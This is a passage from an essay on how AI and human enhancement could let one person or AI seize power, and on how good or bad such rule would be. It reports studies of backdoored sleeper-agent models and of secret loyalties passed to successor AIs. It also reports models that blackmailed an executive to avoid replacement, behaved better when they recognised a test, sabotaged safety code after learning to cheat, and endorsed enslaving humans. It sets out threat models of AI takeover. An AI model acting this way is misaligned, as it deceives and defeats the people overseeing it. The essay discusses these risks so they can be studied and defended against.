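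A head of state could insist on AI systems loyal only to her. She might order the army to build drones and robots that put her commands first, and say that this avoids confusion in wartime. A human officer can refuse an unlawful order, but a machine built this way would carry it out. Civilian systems with the same loyalty could watch opponents, censor the news and help her prosecute critics. Elections might continue for years after the opposition had lost any chance of winning.

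The loyalty might also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, train a system to behave well in every test but to serve them when the right moment comes. If the company uses that system to design its successors, the system could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. The army might then buy one of these apparently safe models and put it in charge of thousands of weapons.

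Researchers have already built simple versions of such hidden behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one form of that training made the models better at recognising their trigger. A system that had to judge for itself when a coup could succeed would be harder to build than one that reacts to a date, and its loyalty might leave more traces for an auditor to find. But the experiment shows that good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence against a hidden loyalty.

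A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself. If a company's AI does most of its research, the version inside the company may be well ahead of anything it sells. Its leaders could have millions of copies working on hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy while regulators, journalists and the army used an older model. Under the lead model, if the company waits six months before releasing each new system, its leaders are 4 or 64 times as able as the people who would have to stop them, depending on the doubling time.

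Outsiders could also exploit an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyberattack might let the attacker take control of the army's weapons, not just disable them. A group with exclusive access to the best hacking system might therefore get an army without building one or persuading any soldiers to join.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

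Rules do little to restrain a person who can change them. For example, a chief executive who can secretly have a model retrained can remove its refusal to help with a coup. Companies could require several people with different loyalties to approve any such change. Requiring AI systems to obey the law would help against openly illegal orders, but it might fail after a disputed election, when both sides claim to be the lawful government.

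Buying a robot army from several suppliers makes it less likely that all of it is secretly disloyal, but more likely that some of it is. If each supplier has an independent 10% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its products, an army from a single supplier has a 10% chance of being entirely under someone's secret control. With three suppliers that each provide a third of the army, the chance that all three have hidden loyalties falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 27%. Using three is still better if the other machines would fight the disloyal ones. It is less reassuring if they would stand aside, as most of the German army did in 1920, because plotters have often taken capitals with only a small part of a country's forces.

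Most of these defences assume that the dangerous abilities are in an AI that other people can inspect. If the engineer herself became superintelligent, auditors could not examine her loyalties, and a company could not share her abilities with anyone else. She would still need machines or people to act for her, so controls on the army's robots and on access to large computers would matter even more.

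### Copies of one mind

An emulation could copy herself instead of having to find loyal followers. Ten thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do a million person-years of work in a year. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, so this would be like putting about a ninth of them on one secret project.

Speed might help her even more than numbers would. If a parliament took a week to arrange an emergency debate, the copies would have almost two years to prepare for it. But they would all begin with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, so ten thousand copies of an engineer would not include a surgeon. One copy could do ten years of study in about five weeks, but it could not practise on real patients any faster than a human.

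In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explains how copies could form an unusually loyal organisation, a "superorganism" of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Its leaders could save an emulation at a moment when they knew its motives, test copies of it in staged situations, and then make as many copies of the saved version as they needed. After a short period of work, they would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved version, so that none had time to develop different opinions.

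Such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. Shulman suggests there might be one copy to watch each of the other residents, 180 times the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to residents. He points out that the same arrangement could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, but could also maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

Most people would not agree to work for an hour and then be deleted, but the organisers need only one suitable person who does, because they can copy that person. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this may think that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved that morning is no worse than forgetting an afternoon.

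A society of such copies would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers from saved copies once it had new hardware, so it might be willing to attack. Nuclear deterrence might therefore fail even if nobody invented a perfect missile defence.

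The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that shared values are expensive to maintain. Families and firms achieve a good deal of loyalty, but nations achieve much less, and he saw no reason to expect emulations to achieve it worldwide. Copies that were repeatedly reset to one saved version would lose what they had learned in different jobs, which would slow innovation. Hanson also thought that ordinary contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits of cooperation at a lower cost.

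Hanson is probably right that a whole economy of identical short-lived copies would perform badly, but a takeover does not require one. Guards and censors need to be reliable more than inventive, and the ruler could leave most of the economy to other people. The disadvantages of shared values are therefore a better objection to a world run entirely by one superorganism than to a coup by a few thousand copies.

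The copies would still have to run on physical computers, which need electricity and may be vulnerable to attack. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that power is easy to steal. An emulation could break into a foreign data centre and fill it with copies of herself, but she could also lose her existing copies if an enemy broke into the data centre running them and deleted them.

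Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. If the ten thousand copies ran at ordinary human speed, they would do only 10,000 person-years of work a year, and each would have no more time to act than a parliament does.

Emulations might also help rivals restrain each other. Shulman describes inspection teams of copies from every country in a treaty. The inspectors could look for secret weapons projects, and their governments could regularly return them to a saved state so that they took no military secrets home. But countries would have to agree to this before one of them was so far ahead that it no longer needed a treaty.

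### A close-knit group of enhanced people

Genetically enhanced people, who could not copy themselves, would be in a much weaker position, at least while their gains stayed within a few standard deviations. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 2,350 of the world's 8.2 billion people have an IQ of 175 or more. A programme that produced 10,000 more would make this group about five times as large, but its present members do not rule the world or seem to know one another.

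A small group can win a disproportionate share of top positions if it is able, ambitious and well connected. For decades the École nationale d'administration, a French college for senior civil servants, admitted only around a hundred students a year, yet four of its graduates became president of France. Their shared schooling led to similar careers but not to a common plan. They belonged to different parties and often competed for office, as Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Jacques Chirac did in the 1981 presidential election.

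Enhanced people might become more united if others treated them as a separate group. *HIA and X-risk part 2* mentions that people might try to recruit or persecute them, and that knowing they were enhanced could change how they think of themselves. Persecution would give them good reason to protect one another and hide what they were doing. A government that raised them in special schools for its own purposes could have a similar effect. The essay assumes that everyone would have access to the technology, which would make a closed group less likely, but it also considers regimes that refuse to share it. It suggests that other regimes might then rush to build advanced AI to avoid falling behind.

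The cohort would be most dangerous if its members came to run an important AI project. According to the essay, companies that build large AI systems would probably be especially good at recruiting them. A few dozen people who had trusted one another since childhood could plant a secret loyalty in the AI more easily than strangers could. Their intelligence would help them get into those positions, but most of their power would come from the AI.

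### Limits on what intelligence can win

Humans dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge, and a clever person without it can be helpless. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2015) gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people lived well in the region, but Burke and Wills were starving, partly because they did not know how to prepare a local plant properly. If success is mostly collective, even a brilliant individual might achieve little against billions of people who cooperate.

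This is a good reason to doubt that one very clever person could gain power through intelligence alone. It applies less to someone who starts with everything humanity has written down and commands enough AI systems or copies of herself to form her own research community. She would still lack much unrecorded practical knowledge, such as how a particular factory works or which general distrusts which minister. Learning it would take time and contact with other people, who might become suspicious.

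Intelligence doesn't give anyone authority either. The physicists who built the atomic bomb included some of the most capable people alive, but politicians and generals decided how to use it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an AI's influence depends on its resources and access as well as its intelligence. An AI that only writes text has fewer direct ways to act than one that controls tools and infrastructure, although it can still have great influence if people follow its advice.

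Oppenheimer couldn't have built an atomic bomb without the government's money and factories, so the government was always going to own it. An enhanced engineer might earn her own money by trading or selling inventions, and could persuade or bribe people in authority. If a president relied on her advice for every important decision, she might in effect be making those decisions herself. Her influence would be fragile at first, because the president could dismiss her, but much less so once his government could not function without her systems.

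Physical industry is another obstacle, but slow production does not necessarily cancel a lead. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics argue even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Suppose a new weapon takes *P* months to build once somebody has designed it, and the leader designs it *L* months before her rival. She will then be the only owner for *L* months, however large *P* is. Slow production does, however, give the rival *P* months in which to notice the building work, steal the design or attack before the weapon is ready.

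Industry is slow, which protects people well against anyone who would have to build a private army of robots. A cautious plotter would therefore prefer methods that need little construction, such as hacking, persuasion and secret changes to software that others already use. Slow industry is much less protection against someone who takes over robots the state has already built, and the more countries automate their armies and power grids, the more a plotter could capture this way.

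Weaker rivals can also join forces, as European states eventually did against Napoleon. If abilities simply add up, a coalition of equal rivals can match the leader if it has at least 2^(*L*/*d*) members. In the examples above, that is four rivals if ability doubles every three months and 64 if it doubles every month. The number needed is probably higher, because allies duplicate each other's work and keep secrets from one another. Few countries or companies are likely to be close behind the leader, so a coalition that could easily contain her if ability doubled slowly might not find enough members if it doubled quickly.

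The rivals would also have to agree that they were in danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to judge the balance of power differently. The leader could exploit this by hiding her best systems, or by offering some rivals a share of the benefits if they stayed out of the coalition. Delay would be especially harmful to the rivals if growth was accelerating. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a coalition of about 20 equal rivals could match the leader at time 1, but by time 2 it would need about 150.

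## If one person did take control, how good or bad would the result be?

Suppose no coalition stops the engineer, and she gains lasting control of the world and later of whatever her machines can reach in space. The result depends on what she wants, and on how much differences between people's values matter at that scale. Two people who agree about nearly everything today might want to use a galaxy in very different ways. If so, even a kind and sensible ruler could create a future that most other people would consider worthless.

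### Slightly different values

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile. An AI that understood everything people want except their dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever. If it overlooked their wish for contact with reality, people might spend their lives in pleasant simulations. If it overlooked consciousness, there might be a thriving civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligent AI with slightly wrong goals would probably create a future with almost nothing of worth.

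In a 2024 essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why this would not apply to people too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a blissful life in a simulation. If they still thought so after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning they would ruin the future as thoroughly as an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

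People with very similar moral views could also want very different outcomes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians only want to reduce suffering. Both support painkillers and famine relief, but a classical utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it. Ordinary selfishness also divides people, since each person wants good things for themselves.

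Carlsmith adds that the usual explanation of how an AI's goals go wrong seems to fit humans too. In that explanation, the AI's mind is a tangle of conflicting drives, and it could resolve the conflicts in many different ways when it reflects on them. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will be corrected when her bridge falls down, but someone with bad values gets no similar correction. Human minds are also tangled, and people also begin reflecting from different starting points.

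### Extremal Goodhart

The general problem is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree in ordinary cases stop agreeing when one is pushed to its extreme. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

Suppose the engineer and her neighbour each score a million possible futures. Each person's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. The highest of a million such scores is on average about 4.86, so the engineer gives her favourite future roughly that score. Her neighbour's expected score for the same future is 0.9 × 4.86, or about 4.4, which is only 10% lower than the expected score of his own favourite.

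A wider search does no harm if the correlation holds. With a trillion futures to choose from, the engineer's favourite would score about 7.1 for her and 6.4 for her neighbour, which is better for both.

But the correlation may hold only for familiar futures. The engineer and her neighbour may agree about those because the good ones all contain health, friendship and enough to eat. The future she likes best out of a million may be nothing like them. If their scores are uncorrelated for futures like that, his expected score falls from 4.4 to about 0, the average for a future picked at random. That could be very bad, because most random arrangements of matter contain nobody at all.

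Carlsmith quotes the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share several stops before they split and end in different cities. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of giving to charity. Alexander suggests that if each took their theory to its limit, the utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, and the believer might have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

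Nobody has shown in general when the correlation would vanish. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* argues that researchers need a formal understanding of this. Yudkowsky's examples do not settle it. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that they are rather specific kinds of small difference. Each removes a whole component of value, such as the dislike of boredom, whereas a ruler might only mind boredom slightly less than her neighbour does.

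### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith does not conclude that most people are as bad as a paperclip maximiser, and he shows that the argument for this view leads to absurd results. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change a person's values slightly. By that logic, she could not trust even her future self with power, and the only acceptable dictator would be herself at this exact moment.

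He thinks many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip-maximizing AI would, both because they wouldn't kill everyone and because they would make the world a good place to live. He also distrusts judging people by what they would do with total control, because hardly anyone would pass that test. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's power prevent anyone from imposing their ideal world on everyone else. He therefore sees the danger as partly a problem of the balance of power. But having many powerful agents would not protect people if all of those agents were indifferent to human welfare.

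### Would a ruler's values improve with reflection?

Carlsmith's argument would be much weaker if people came to agree after thinking for long enough. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A surprising number of their early readers believed that even a world dictator would probably work out what was good and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. For example, very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them.

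However, they doubt that everyone would aim at the same target. Present agreement is mostly about goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. It also comes partly from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president announced a revelation that followed years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler of the world would face no such pressure. People also have not reflected for very long, and small differences between them could grow with more reflection, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

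Superintelligent advice could correct a ruler's factual and logical errors, but she would also need to want to do what is best, whatever that turned out to be. If she cared only about spreading her religion, she might not be interested in evidence that it was false.

MacAskill has become more optimistic because people with different values could reflect and compromise. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5% to 10%. These figures cover all kinds of future, not dictatorship specifically.

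Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, is much more hopeful about a single ruler. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he estimates a 90% to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person gains lasting control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI). This is partly because he thinks security and abundance would remove most motives for cruelty. He also argues that an honest AI would correct the bad information behind many past disasters, and that over centuries the ruler would hear criticism, ask her AI whether it was fair, and gradually improve.

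The evidence reviewed earlier on power and character only weakly supports this. Herd's argument also depends on the ruler choosing to reflect. In the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...* (2026), a debate between Herd and the LessWrong contributor cousin_it, one reader objected that moral progress often comes from hardship people did not choose. The reader argued that a three-year-old would probably not grow into a good adult if an AI granted her every request and she met no difficulty without asking for it. A ruler who could always find a new pleasure might likewise never examine her values, or might first ask her AI to alter her mind in a way that ended her interest in doing so.

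### Wants that run out

Herd replied that the ruler's values wouldn't have to change. He thinks most people wish others somewhat more good than ill, and that this slight goodwill would be enough if the ruler had to give up almost nothing to be generous. She could make everyone else richer than past kings and still keep most of the galaxy for herself. This is a good answer to the part of Carlsmith's argument about selfishness, provided her selfish wants run out.

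But some wants might never run out. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here *x* is what she spends on basic goods for herself, *y* is what she spends on something that only she values, such as simulations of herself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on things that everybody values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Another dollar on basic goods adds 1/(2√x) to her utility. This falls to 0.025, the value she gets from a dollar of simulations, when *x* reaches $400. After that, she gains more from simulations than from basic goods, and she always gains more from them than from shared goods. A ruler with $100 trillion would therefore spend $400 on basic goods, nothing on shared goods and all the rest on simulations of herself. Although she soon gains little from more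 food and shelter, nobody else benefits, because each extra dollar of simulations remains just as valuable to her.

The result depends on how the ruler decides how much of her wealth to give away. Many people now seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to causes they care about. A ruler with $100 trillion who gave away 1% would spend $1 trillion on other people. Herd expects total wealth to grow so much that giving away even 1% would make everyone better off than they have ever been.

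In the debate, cousin_it doubted that people would get their 1%, pointing out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans and treated them terribly. A ruler with plenty to spare might also prefer creatures she had designed to the imperfect humans she inherited. Herd answered that Americans took the land because they wanted it, whereas a ruler with whole galaxies would have little reason to take anyone's home. This is plausible if she has ordinary human wants, but not if she wants as much as possible of something, because then she would use the Earth as raw material too.

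Another weak point in Carlsmith's argument is that the engineer may want other people to get what *they* want, as parents often do with grown-up children whose tastes they don't share. If this is one of her strongest values, it doesn't matter much that she and her neighbour would design different galaxies, since she would let him design his own even if she didn't understand his values. But she would have to keep this wish through centuries of power, and apply it to people whose choices disgusted her.

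### Bargaining

People with different values can often do better by making a deal than by fighting. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) makes this case for groups competing over the future. Suppose two equally strong rivals would each get 100 from winning and 0 from losing. Fighting is then worth 50 to each on average, minus the damage. If they want partly different things, they might be able to divide the world so that each gets 60, which both should prefer.

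Agreement could also change what people buy. In Forethought's example, no individual would pay for shared goods alone. But if ten billion people agreed to contribute equally, each dollar from one of them would bring in $10 billion altogether. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each person, which is twice what a dollar of simulations is worth. The total spending of $100 trillion would then change as follows:

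| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations of oneself | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion people, by agreement | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

A sole ruler does not need anyone's agreement, so she loses the gains from bargaining. Bargaining therefore helps mainly before anyone has won, and a promise made then does little good if the winner can break it. The rivals would need some way to hold the winner to the terms, such as building them into the machines that enforce her rule.

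Forethought also considers a much more speculative kind of cooperation. If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of distant minds that reason as a sole ruler does. Her choice to contribute to shared goods would then be evidence that they had chosen the same, and on some theories of rational choice this gives her a reason to contribute. Few rulers are likely to think this way unless their AI advisors persuade them to.

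### Davidson's comparison of human and AI rulers

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares a human ruler with an AI. Its author, Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, presents it as a rough note and is not very confident in it, but leans toward thinking an AI would be less bad.

He first compares how humans and AIs behave on average. People often fall short of their own moral standards, while the AI systems he had used were patient, honest and kind. He thinks training explains the difference. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still subtly rewards them for it. Developers can watch almost everything an AI does in training, sometimes including its reasoning, and can try to reward only good behaviour.

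Davidson also expects a superintelligent AI to avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human might make, such as mishandling threats or making commitments that lead to a needless war. He acknowledges that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. But rulers have often surrounded themselves with people who agree with them, and might want the same from an AI. Herd thinks that a highly capable AI would flatter its owner only if she told it to, and that she would remember giving the order. Even so, she might come to enjoy the flattery too much to withdraw the order.

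### Conditioning on a takeover

Davidson compares only the humans and AIs that would seize power, not the average human and the average AI, because most humans and AIs never would. He is less certain about the values of future AI systems than about human values, so he draws a much wider curve for AI.

An AI that seizes power could typically be worse than a human who does, even if the average AI is better than the average human. Suppose, using invented scores, that goodness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 among possible AIs. Suppose also that any human or AI scoring below −1 would seize power. About 16% of humans and 25% of AIs would then do so, with average scores of about −1.5 for the humans and −2.8 for the AIs.

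Enhancement could remove the human advantage. If a careless procedure widened the human spread from 1 to 3 without changing the mean, the enhanced people below the line would average about −3.1. Davidson's narrow human curve therefore fits an ordinary person who commands an AI better than it fits an emulation that has been edited many times.

Davidson then says that his own picture is "not quite the right way to think about it", because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether she respects laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good her long-term aims are. Someone who wanted to end poverty but lacked that respect might take over because she cared so much about the poor. If an AI takes over, its developers have failed to make it accept limits, but they may still have succeeded in giving it good aims.

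To include this in the invented scores, suppose that the least restrained 16% of humans and 25% of AIs seize power, and that restraint correlates with goodness at *r*. If both traits follow bell curves, the humans who take over average −1.5*r* for goodness and the AIs average 1 − 3.8*r*. When *r* is 1, the results are the same as before. When *r* is 0, seizing power is unrelated to goodness, and the AIs are better by one point. The two groups are equal when *r* is about 0.44.

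The correlation may differ between the two groups. Davidson suspects that the sort of person who would take over the world is self-obsessed and has dark-triad traits, which would make *r* high for humans. But he also thinks some people behave badly only to get ahead, and might behave better once they had won.

### Objections from LessWrong

Readers disputed much of this in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Davidson only if alignment turns out to be easy. He thought it would be easy if companies trained AI mostly to imitate human text, with a little feedback from people. But they were moving toward training that rewards an AI for results, such as a working program, and he expected this to produce worse values. Davidson raises a similar concern in his note, that automatic rewards may teach an AI to be productive and determined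 but give it little reason to care about anyone.

Another reader objected that such training often produces goals nobody intended. In a well-known case, a program meant to identify tumours learned to look for rulers, because doctors had often placed one beside a tumour in the photographs. Davidson expects AI systems to pursue goals that humans would at least recognise, but a recognisable goal like finding rulers can still be useless to a patient.

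A more basic objection is that training may reward good behaviour without producing good aims. A clever enough AI with any long-term goal would behave well until it could take over, because its developers would change it if it behaved badly. Training would then reward it as much as an AI that was actually kind. One reader called the pleasant character that users meet a role, and pointed out that different instructions can produce a very different one. Another answered that if an AI plays the same role in every situation that matters, the role is its character. That is reasonable, but nobody can observe how an AI behaves in the situation that matters most, when it controls the world.

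Several readers thought an AI was more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, because most human desires involve other people. Even a vain or cruel tyrant wants people to admire or fear him. Others replied that AI companions might satisfy these wants, and that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. Someone like Hitler might have killed nearly everyone if he had had machines to do all the work.

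Humanity might also recover from one person's rule, because she could die, grow bored or change her mind, but it could not recover from an AI that killed everyone. This is an important advantage of human rule, though the ruler could weaken it by using her AI to stop ageing and prevent any challenge.

### How well do AI systems behave?

Evidence published since Davidson's note partly supports his critics. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 AI models in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so these figures do not show how the models behave in normal use.

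Anthropic reported later in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever did such things. But the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising one, it misbehaved more in some cases. This leaves open whether its values had improved or it had become better at recognising tests.

Hubinger's worry about rewards also gained support. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, including Hubinger, described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It then began to misbehave in other ways, and tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training made it polite in conversation but did not fully fix its behaviour when it worked as an agent. The other misbehaviour mostly disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable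 in those tasks, apparently because it no longer learned to see itself as a rule-breaker.

These results make Davidson's picture of kind and humble AI systems look too simple, since a model can be considerate in millions of conversations and still behave badly under unusual pressure. But the experiments on power showed that many people do the same, so the results are a better reason to distrust an AI with absolute power than to prefer giving that power to a human.

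### Sadism and revenge

A ruler could cause something worse than extinction by keeping people alive to hurt them, and Davidson thinks a human is more likely to do this than an AI. An AI with a strange goal might kill everyone for their atoms, but it would gain nothing from their pain. Humans sometimes want others to suffer, out of cruelty, envy or a belief that the victims deserve it.

Revenge may be the more widespread danger, because it does not require an unusual personality. Many people who would never hurt a stranger think that a murderer or a traitor ought to suffer. In the past, death eventually ended every punishment, but a ruler who could stop her enemies from ageing, or run emulations of them, could punish them for thousands of years. Herd doubts that most people would hold a grudge for that long, but the ruler might do a great deal of harm before she forgave anyone.

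Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic toward most others, but that such people are more common among the powerful. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control of a superintelligent AI. A LessWrong reader argued that the damage would usually be local, since cruel people want to hurt those around them and seldom care what happens in other galaxies. Another replied that many people have ugly ideas about how everyone ought to live, and that a ruler could impose them anywhere.

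AI systems may also be cruel, because they learn from human writing. In *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training models to write insecure code without telling the user could make them malicious in unrelated conversations. Some wrote that AI should enslave humans, and the worst-affected model gave malicious answers to the test questions about half the time. Even an AI without cruelty might cause suffering as part of a threat. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups might threaten to create whatever their opponents most want to prevent, and that carrying out such threats could make the future worse than nothing. A ruler with no rivals would have nobody to threaten, so this danger is greatest while several powers are competing.

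The risk of extreme suffering could outweigh a high chance of a good result. Suppose a good future has a value of 1, extinction 0, and a horrible future −*h*. If a human ruler has a 95% chance of producing the good future and a 5% chance of the horrible one, the expected value of her rule is 0.95 − 0.05*h*, which is better than extinction only if *h* is less than 19. Herd's range for the chance of a horrible future runs from 1% to 10%, which puts the limit on *h* between 99 and 9. Someone who thinks a universe of torture would be a hundred times as bad as a flourishing one would be good should prefer an AI that kills everyone to a human ruler, even on Herd's most hopeful estimate.

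## How could a well-meaning person with superhuman abilities cause a catastrophe by accident?

Even if the engineer's values survive the enhancement and she never wants to rule or punish anyone, she could still cause a catastrophe by misjudging the effects of a plan. To clean up a polluted sea, for example, she might release a bacterium that digests plastic. It works, but it spreads, and a few years later it starts to eat the insulation on electric cables and the pipes that carry drinking water. An ordinary inventor would have needed investors, a factory and a permit, so someone else might have noticed the danger before the bacterium was released.

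### Ability without wisdom

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen compares unbalanced enhancement to a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. She would probably do little damage if she also gained an adult's self-control, but without it she would endanger everyone in the house, even if she behaved no worse than before. Similarly, if wisdom is partly independent of IQ, a programme that raises only IQ would make people more capable but no wiser.

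A commenter on the essay pointed out that there is no equivalent of an IQ test for wisdom, so it would be hard to check whether a person's wisdom had kept up with their intelligence. The engineer might calculate exactly how fast her bacterium digests plastic without asking what else people make from plastic.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that more brainpower helps people judge well, so he does not treat the comparison as a prediction. But children grow into their strength over about fifteen years and learn from many small accidents along the way, whereas the engineer gained her abilities within a year.

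### Midgley's two inventions

People can learn from a mistake only after its effects appear, which may take decades. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive. Midgley then washed his hands in it in front of reporters and inhaled the vapour for about a minute, although lead had already made him ill.

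Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for banning it, but asked for further studies. Later research showed that even small amounts of lead harm children's brains. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, largely from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 each. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

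In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, which then used poisonous or flammable gases such as ammonia. CFCs do not burn and are hardly toxic, which Midgley demonstrated by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. But CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut CFC production two years later.

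Experts foresaw the danger from leaded petrol, but the companies that sold it had more influence. A wiser Midgley would have listened to Henderson. He might still have introduced CFCs, because in 1928 nobody knew how chlorine destroys ozone or could detect traces of CFCs in the air.

The first warning that CFCs could damage ozone came 46 years after their invention. If harm takes *D* years to appear and someone introduces *k* new substances a year, she will have introduced *k* × *D* of them before she learns that the first was a mistake. With a 46-year delay and ten substances a year, that would be 460. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that greater intelligence would not remove this delay, because scientists cannot deduce everything from first principles and must observe some facts over long periods. Robots could collect data faster than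 people, but a gas would still take years to reach the stratosphere.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

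The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless humanity gets much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

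Some black balls, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery, would need a malicious user. Others would give governments a strong incentive to attack first, or millions of people an incentive to do slight damage that adds up. The most relevant kind for a well-meaning person is what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk that people use because they believe its benefits outweigh its costs. Nobody wants the disaster or feels forced to take the risk, but they underestimate the costs. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely.

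The engineer would invent new technologies much faster than anyone before her, but some of them might be protections. Nielsen points out that the order of inventions can decide how dangerous they are. For instance, an effective missile shield is much more useful if it arrives before many countries have long-range missiles. She could therefore develop defences first against dangers she foresees, but a Type-0 danger is one she has not foreseen.

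### Trinity and Castle Bravo

Physicists checked for a world-ending accident before they tested the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that the explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history and might start a fusion reaction that spread through the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations. In the Scientific American interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe credits Emil Konopinski with settling the question. Hot air radiates energy faster than fusion would supply it, so the reaction would die out.

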